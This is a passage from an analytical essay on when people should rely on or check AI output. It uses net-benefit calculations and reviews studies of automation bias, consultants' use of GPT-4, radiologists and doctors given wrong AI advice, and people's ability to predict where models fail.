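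Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Medical researchers have the same problem with tests that send some patients for a biopsy they don't need. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit to deal with it. The user first chooses a threshold, the lowest probability of failure at which a task is worth flagging. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Net benefit is then

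sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × odds at the threshold.

The rule's net benefit is 0.07 − 0.18/9, or 0.05. This makes it worth as much as a rule that caught 50 failures in every 1,000 tasks and raised no false alarms. Flagging nothing always scores 0, and flagging everything also scores 0 here because the base rate equals the threshold.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* calculates the threshold by dividing the loss from a false alarm by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct flag. If a flag means doing the task by hand, a false alarm wastes 55 minutes of the office worker's time and a correct flag saves her 545 minutes, so her threshold is 9.2%, close to the 10% in the example.

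The failure rate is 4% among the cleared tasks and 28% among the flagged ones, so the rule beats both flagging everything and flagging nothing for anyone whose threshold lies between those rates. Someone with a threshold of 2% should flag everything, because even the cleared tasks fail too often for them. Someone with a threshold of 40% would accept even the flagged tasks and doesn't need the rule.

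If the AI improves until only 1% of tasks are failure tasks, a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity catches seven failures in 1,000 tasks, misses three and raises 198 false alarms. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold falls to −0.015, which is worse than having no rule. Measuring the effect in minutes, with the figures from the contract example, leads to the same conclusion.

| Policy | Minutes per task, 10% failure tasks | Minutes per task, 1% failure tasks |
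|---|---|---|
| Do everything by hand | 60 | 60 |
| Use AI for everything, unchecked | 65 | 11 |
| Use AI for everything, checked (d = 60%) | 47.6 | 22.8 |
| Follow the rule, check flagged tasks (d = 60%) | 46.1 | 11.8 |
| Follow the rule, do flagged tasks by hand | 36.8 | 18.1 |

At the higher base rate, the rule saves a lot of time if people do the flagged tasks by hand, but hardly any if they check the AI's output instead. More than a quarter of the flagged tasks are failures, and a check that misses 40% of errors lets too many through. With a detection rate of 20%, following the rule and checking the flagged tasks would take 61.2 minutes, slightly more than doing everything by hand. Doing the flagged tasks by hand avoids this problem because nobody has to spot an error.

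At the lower base rate, both versions of the rule do worse than unchecked use. Even this comparison is biased in the rule's favor, because it assumes that the rule flags the remaining failures as reliably as it flagged the old ones. A list that still includes arithmetic as a weakness may flag tasks that AI now does well and miss the ones it still gets wrong.

### When average accuracy misleads

The rule is useful at the 10% base rate because it separates tasks on which the AI is right 96% of the time from tasks on which it is right 72% of the time. For someone who knows only the 90% average, the best option is to check everything, which takes 47.6 minutes a task. Gans (2026) explains this advantage more generally in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. In the model, an AI has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. It is least reliable in the middle of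 a long gap, but users can't see where the gaps are.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. If she thinks anything over 6 metres is unsafe, she will wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe. The spans represent the gaps between known points. When those points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

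Published accuracy scores are too high when an evaluation counts every gap once or takes too many tasks from areas the AI knows well. A test on a fair sample of the tasks people bring would give the right average, but it wouldn't show them which tasks the AI does badly.

A user who can see the gaps can rely on the AI where they are short and avoid it where they are long, and so benefit from an AI that would be too risky to use for everything. In the model, this information always has some value, but it becomes less valuable as an AI improves past the point where it is good enough to use blindly. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, so the long gaps stay just as long relative to the short ones. A better AI can therefore still surprise people, and Gans shows that learning from experience where it is reliable can be slow when tasks vary in many ways. A triage rule is meant to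 show people in advance roughly where the gaps are, but if its classes don't match the real gaps, people are no better off than if they knew only the AI's average reliability.

### Can users estimate any of this?

An obvious objection is that nobody deciding whether to use AI output knows p, d or L, though people do seem to weigh similar things informally. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Reasons for not checking included low stakes, trust in the output and the time it would take. But people can consider the right things and still estimate them badly.

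Often a rough figure is enough. The office worker only needs to know whether she would catch more than about 37% of errors. It doesn't matter whether she would catch 55% or 65%, because checked use is best either way. Vickers and colleagues similarly recommend settling on a reasonable range of thresholds and seeing whether one option is best throughout it.

Lijo calculates how large L would have to be to change the decision, which avoids the need to know L itself. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using if an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants working alone were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes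 but were right only 60% of the time. The tool was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes, and a client would probably consider the harm much greater.

The objection is strongest against the detection rate, because people don't see the errors they miss. A worker who has never found a mistake in the chatbot's summaries can't tell from her own experience whether there were none or she overlooked them all.

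An organisation is better placed to find out, since it can have someone else audit the work. Lijo calculates that the number of audits needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some limit is about three divided by that limit, provided none of the audits finds an error. In the contract example, a worker who catches 60% of errors could stop checking once the chatbot's error rate fell below 4.6%, and showing that would take about 65 audited summaries with no errors. A large contracts department might produce that many in a few weeks. But the auditors would have to read each contract in full, because otherwise they could miss errors and count a faulty summary as correct.

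## Can people sort tasks by what AI can do?

A contracts department can use an audit to learn how often its chatbot fails, but not which future tasks it will fail on. An office worker has to guess that from the task itself, before she sees any output. She can use a list of tasks instead of guessing only if her task clearly matches an entry, and most flowcharts still require her to guess.

### The consultants' experiment

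The best-known evidence that such guesses go wrong is the experiment with management consultants to which Lijo applied the break-even calculation. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did a task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

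About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as brainstorming, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. The other half recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted everything in.

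| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: share with the correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: average time in minutes | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Brand: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made the consultants much better at the shoe work and much worse at the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on different sides of it. The consultants were working in their own field, on a kind of case the firm uses in job interviews, and were free to ignore GPT-4.

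The group with the overview did best on the shoe task and worst on the brand case. The difference between the two AI groups on the brand case is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the overview protected anyone. It taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, not how to tell where it fails. The overview group also finished nearly five minutes sooner than the other AI group, which would fit with checking less. Employers shouldn't expect a short course on prompting to make staff better at choosing tasks for AI.

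The last row of the table shows that graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager would have had less reason to suspect a wrong recommendation if the consultant had used GPT-4.

The experiment is limited evidence about whether people can sort tasks. The researchers chose a single task to defeat the model, so the results don't show how often consultants meet such tasks. If it is one task in five, the firm has a serious problem, but if it is one in 500, the gains on the other 499 probably matter more. The researchers also didn't ask the consultants which tasks they thought GPT-4 could do. The drop in correct answers may therefore combine consultants who believed it could handle the brand case, those who never considered the question, and those who had doubts but failed to find the mistake.

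Tiulkanov's flowchart would have done reasonably well here. Ideas for a shoe don't have to be true, so most of the shoe work is "safe", while the brand recommendation has to be right and would need checking. But under the flowchart, every brand case would need checking, including those GPT-4 would have got right. The flowchart separates the two tasks by what is at stake, so it matches GPT-4's abilities here only by luck.

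### What people infer from a success

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people try a few questions and infer how it would do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the "human generalization function". It maps what a person has seen an AI get right or wrong to a belief about how it would do on another question.

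To measure it, the researchers asked people in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked whether that changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change. For example, seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom did little to raise people's confidence in a model's arithmetic. The changes that did occur were fairly regular, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict from the text of two questions whether the first would affect beliefs about the second. According to its predictions, a wrong answer is more likely to change someone's mind than a right one (46% against 32%).

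People can generalise about a model's abilities in a regular way and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who tries both might rightly use the first only for arithmetic but wrongly conclude that the second can do all of mathematics. If she has equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model correctly answers everything she gives it, while the second, though more capable, answers only two thirds correctly.

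This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the user also gets twice as many correct answers from the second model. She is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is often true for contracts but seldom for ideas for a shoe.

Vafa and colleagues also looked for this pattern in eight real models, by comparing the models' answers with what people would probably expect after seeing one earlier answer. They scored the match from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the best match (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst (0.466) for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. The order reversed for a user who wants to be 99% sure, with Alpaca first (0.392) and GPT-4 last (0.379).

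The claim that a stronger model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it comes from that reversal, which is weak support. The gap is tiny, and the beliefs are a computer's predictions of what people would think. At the 99% level, nearly all the weight also falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would feel about those questions, regardless of how many there are. GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes than Alpaca, so a user who doubted both equally would still act on fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating the failures of the strongest model than those of the weakest. No one seems to have repeated this ranking with current models.

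Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make these errors because they assume that what is hard for a human is hard for an AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT got 82% correct and people got 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants then predicted, for money, whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found harder. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions about people, when it should have had no effect.

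They learned from examples in the same way. A failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it more than a success on an easy one. This makes sense when judging people. A paralegal who can explain the case law on indemnities can surely copy a notice period correctly, so the office worker wouldn't check. If she applies the same reasoning to a chatbot, an impressive answer on a difficult point will make her less careful with the simple ones.

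It can also make people give up on a good system. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot that is usually accurate. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, comparable to answering that question with advice about baby food. Parents who saw the strange mistakes were less likely to choose a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%), though both kinds were equally useless. A chart that prompts people to think about how well the AI has done so far would encourage both errors.

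### Beliefs that carry over

Most people now use one chatbot for everything, which encourages them to form one overall opinion of it. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how far people's opinion of an AI on one task carries over to the next. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct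 answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

When someone's opinion of the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable, because a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, and three points in ten is modest. Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over as a mistake, on the grounds that a rational person would start afresh with an unrelated task. The carry-over was unhelpful in this study because the researchers had set the three accuracies themselves.

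The slow pace of learning is more of a concern. Within each task, people moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence) would require given their own starting beliefs. For example, if someone starts out thinking the assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, and then sees it get three out of ten grammar questions right, her estimate should fall to 50%. If she moves half as far, she ends at 60%, and still expects the assistant to be right more often than not, even though it got seven of the ten questions wrong.

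People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer. People who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often. People who said before the experiment that they tend to trust automation started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, by about eight points for each point on a five-point trust scale. Two colleagues using the same chatbot could therefore classify the same task differently before either has seen any output.

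### What current models still get wrong

Much of this evidence, like the standard examples of odd failures, concerns models that are now several generations old. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) collects several of these examples. One model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Another correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote poems that broke it.

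Current models have far fewer such gaps, but still some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four near-copies, which differ in details such as names, order or layout. When people tried one question from each group, they got 91% right. Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as search or code.

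| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These scores aren't base rates either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Everyday questions should produce fewer errors, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the number.

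People and models found different things hard. Among the questions Kelly and colleagues considered for the test, people did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76% right) and best on questions about images (84%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on images (83%). The two sets of questions weren't identical, so only the order is comparable, but someone who judged the models by her own difficulties would expect the reverse of the order they showed. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the models' scores, but the mismatch that misled Dreyfuss and Raux's participants clearly exists in models from late 2026.

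Because of the weakness with images, a triage rule could treat questions with pictures as a separate class. Mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so flagging every question with a picture would have caught at least that share. But 58% of the questions had pictures, so flagging the same number at random would have caught 58% of the errors. The rule would probably do better in ordinary use, where the text questions haven't been chosen to make a model fail.

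Beyond broad categories such as "has a picture", it is hard to describe which questions AI will fail. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions of a question, it usually failed just one version and got the other three right every time. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and had hardly any trouble with the other three, although all four had the same logic and were meant to be equally difficult. A chart of task types could not separate the failed version from the others, and trying the chatbot on a similar question first would have been falsely reassuring.

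Asking again doesn't help much with the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four. Nearly all its mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time, so a user who repeated the question to check the answer would usually have seen the same wrong answer.

The cause was easier to recognise in 8% of wrong answers, where the model overlooked a detail that the question had changed and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Arbel and Hoffman's models had similar trouble with unusual contract terms. Asking whether anything about a task is unusual might therefore be a better way to screen it than asking whether it is difficult.

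### Learning from one's own experience

Months of using AI in their own work might teach people to sort tasks better, but only if they can tell when it helped. In a 2025 trial, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether experienced programmers could tell. According to Simon Willison, who blogs about AI and software, 16 developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

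Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet they thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). They misjudged its effect even though they knew their own projects and had just done the work. A developer can't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so she has nothing to check her impression against.

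The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

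The 2025 developers' belief that AI sped them up was false at the time but may have become true later. That doesn't make their judgement better, since they held the same belief when AI was slowing them down. The trial also measured time, and a developer can misjudge how long a task took and still know whether the code works.

Newer data weakly suggest that developers can tell which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on an online forum, estimated that AI sped up tasks by 12% when developers had predicted it would save them at least an hour, and by 5% otherwise. Their ranking of the tasks was right on average, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimates. If developers did hold back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, the true difference could be larger.

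### Feedback and better models

People do better when they get regular feedback and the types of task are clear. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI. Half the problems were marked blue and half green. Humans got 78% of the blue problems right, compared with 66% for the AI, while the AI got 66% of the green problems right, compared with 23% for humans. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had succeeded. At the end, 55% chose the best policy, which was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI.

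In that version, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box" with no human features, 73% chose the best policy, and the share who gave everything to the AI fell from 34% to 15%. They attribute this to people being less inclined to judge the box as they would a person. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that a chatbot's design can matter as much as a chart's wording.

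Biswas and colleagues' participants also learned, though slowly, to rely on the AI more for travel and pictures, where it was usually right, than for grammar, where it was usually wrong.

Participants had a much easier task than office workers do. The researchers had already sorted the problems into blue and green, so participants only had to discover which colour suited the AI. Even so, 45% of those with the human-like AI chose badly. Participants also found out immediately whether an answer was right. An office worker has to work out the categories herself, and may not learn that a notice period was wrong until she hears from the supplier's lawyer. People can be taught where an AI fails instead of having to discover it themselves, but someone has to know where it fails first.

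Poor sorting also does less harm when few tasks fail. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, the best policy would produce 14.4 successes on 20 problems, ten of each colour. Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving everything to humans would produce 10.1. The people who overused the AI lost only about one success per 20 problems.

This argument gets stronger as models improve. In the contract example, once only 1% of tasks were failure tasks, using the chatbot unchecked took less time on average than following the rule. Such improvements can come quickly. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the share of answers that weren't correct fell from 14.3% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 6.6% with Claude Fable 5.2. A worker who was very bad at sorting tasks would have gained more from that update than from most training courses.

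Workers also find it harder to learn where a better model fails, because they encounter fewer failures. A worker has an even chance of encountering a failure within seven tasks if the model fails on one in ten, but she needs 69 tasks if it fails on one in 100. By then she has seen dozens of good answers and has probably stopped wondering which tasks are risky. If she notices only 60% of errors, she needs about 115 tasks at the one-in-100 rate for an even chance of catching one.

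## Can people tell when an AI answer is wrong?

The detection rates in the contract example, 60% and 20%, are invented. Most triage rules end with an instruction to check the output, which helps little if the true rate is near 20%. Researchers usually estimate this rate by planting errors in an AI's advice and counting how often people go along with them. Many of these experiments use doctors, who should be good at catching such errors. A radiologist looking at a breast scan, for example, can honestly answer yes to the question in Tiulkanov's flowchart about whether she has the expertise to verify the output.

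### Doctors with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

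| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column would include any radiologists who copied a correct suggestion, so it doesn't show what they can do on their own. The last column gives a minimum for how often each group rejected wrong suggestions. Anyone who gave the correct grade despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected it, but others may have rejected it and then picked another wrong grade. In the contract example, checking was worthwhile only above a detection rate of 37%. The very experienced group would exceed that rate, but the other two might not.

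These percentages probably don't carry over to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less than 30% of the time, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. It isn't clear whether radiologists would do better or worse in a hospital. They may take more care with real patients, but they may also be less alert to errors that turn up once in 100 images rather than once in every three or four.

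A doctor can also agree with a wrong suggestion because she would have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could tell this apart from copying because they ran an AI assistant in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was on the screen and 38.8% if it wasn't. These figures suggest that more than two thirds of the matches would have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (P = .09). The assistant was useful overall, since doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see it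 and 62.3% when they couldn't. One of the three authors lists the assistant's maker as an affiliation.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also compared people's judgments with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's marks. The very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, so a different set of experts could easily have given a different result, but this one fits with the mammography experiment, where experience also helped.

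Advice can mislead by leaving something out, as Skitka's automated aid did when it failed to announce an event. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The AI had marked nothing on these images, so the readers had no wrong suggestion to reject. An office worker faces the same problem when a chatbot's summary leaves out a clause.

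Language models have misled doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

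Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave an average score of 84.9% to doctors with unaltered advice and 73.3% to doctors whose advice included planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages seem to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had the same advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group still got about 62% of the cases with faulty advice right. That is much better than the radiologists did in Dratsch's study, though some of the doctors may never have looked at the faulty recommendation.

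Every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It shows only that doctors still missed many errors after the training.

The same problems occur with human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses about equally in both cases.

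### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to use it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

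In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. In another, participants' average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Among all the participants with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

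| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and AI answer appears unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
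| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Financial incentives helped a little. Participants who had them got more answers right in all three experiments, and in the experiment with reminders they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But no group with AI declined to answer more than 8% of the questions.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it, as summaries now do in search engines. Participants who saw it and had money at stake got 14% of the questions right, declined to answer 7%, and got the other 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions. Participants without AI lost about four cents, and anyone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

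People may have been sensibly delegating to the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they weren't because its advice was bad. Participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked the questions to make the AI fail, and someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer to no answer. The loss of right answers is harder to defend. People with AI answered more questions than people without it and still got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they would have got right alone.

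The harm from readily accepting an AI's answers depends on how often the AI is wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right. If participants had used one of those models, accepting its answers just as readily might have raised their scores. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

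Shaw and Nave (2026) also saw confidence rise as accuracy fell when people consulted an AI that was wrong. They secretly varied whether the AI's answers were correct in a series of experiments, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise. Neither incentives nor time pressure got rid of the pattern. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which suggests that people stop thinking. The fall in accuracy and rise in confidence don't establish that by themselves, because someone who thinks carefully about a wrong answer and finds it convincing will also end up wrong and confident.

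The effect of money gives some support for asking about responsibility, as Tiulkanov's chart and others do. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Skitka and others in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer commission errors. But ticking a box to accept responsibility for mistakes that may never come to light is a much weaker incentive than losing ten cents for every mistake, with a reminder each time.

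The rise in confidence is a problem for the question about expertise, which asks users whether they could verify the output. If a fluent answer makes people overconfident, they are more likely to say yes after reading it. They would probably do better to answer the question before opening the chatbot, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Waiting for something to look wrong

In ordinary use, people decide for themselves when to check AI output, and nobody plants errors or pays them to find any. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, three quarters of those who answered said they check at least sometimes. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The true share who wait for something suspicious could be much higher, because the question was open-ended and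 many people who do this may not have thought to mention it. Some respondents had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool.

Checking only the answers that look suspicious saves time, but it misses every error that looks fine. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's mistakes look odd, and a check exposes 90% of those. The user catches 36% of all the mistakes, and even a perfect check would catch only 40%. That may be good enough when a mistake does little harm, since she spends hardly any time checking, but it isn't good enough for a cancellation notice.

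The mistakes that matter often look normal. Suppose most of the company's supply contracts require 30 days' notice, but this one requires 90. A summary that wrongly says 30 would look normal, while the correct figure might well make the office worker suspicious. Language models seem prone to this sort of mistake, given their trouble with unusual contract terms and altered puzzles.

Whether users suspect an error also depends on what they already know. Someone who has never read a supply contract has nothing to compare the notice period with, so almost any figure will look plausible. A missing clause won't look odd even to an experienced reader if the rest of the page reads well.

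Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when a result looks suspicious may not check when the only errors are hard to spot. They also expect that people's inclination to check will change as mistakes become rarer or subtler.

A fixed list of things to look up avoids some of this. The office worker could look up the notice period, termination terms and indemnities in every contract, however good the summary looks. She would catch errors in the summary of those terms, including omissions, but miss errors elsewhere. The survey suggests that people would welcome specific instructions like these. When respondents marked up sample notices, they liked reminders to check the results and disliked statements that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already believed. Several wanted to know how to check. However, Kelley and colleagues measured only what people liked, and the notices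 they liked may not help them catch more errors.

### Explanations, agreement and probabilities

AI tools can show reasons or a confidence score with an answer. Designers hope this will help people spot bad answers, but the evidence on showing reasons is mostly discouraging.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. People who saw only the overall verdict made the right decision 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who saw everything.

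This mostly reflects more agreement with the AI rather than better judgement. People who saw everything followed right advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, but they also followed wrong advice 64.6% of the time, up from 56.2%. The difference between the two rates, a rough measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, rose only slightly, from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. All four groups would have done better by following the AI every time, which would have scored 75%.

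People treated agreement between the two partial verdicts as proof that the AI was right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. But when the verdicts agreed, people who could see them overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. Seeing the verdicts disagree made no difference. Both verdicts came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. An office worker who asks a chatbot to double-check its own summary may be falsely reassured in the same way, especially if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on *Humanity's First Exam*.

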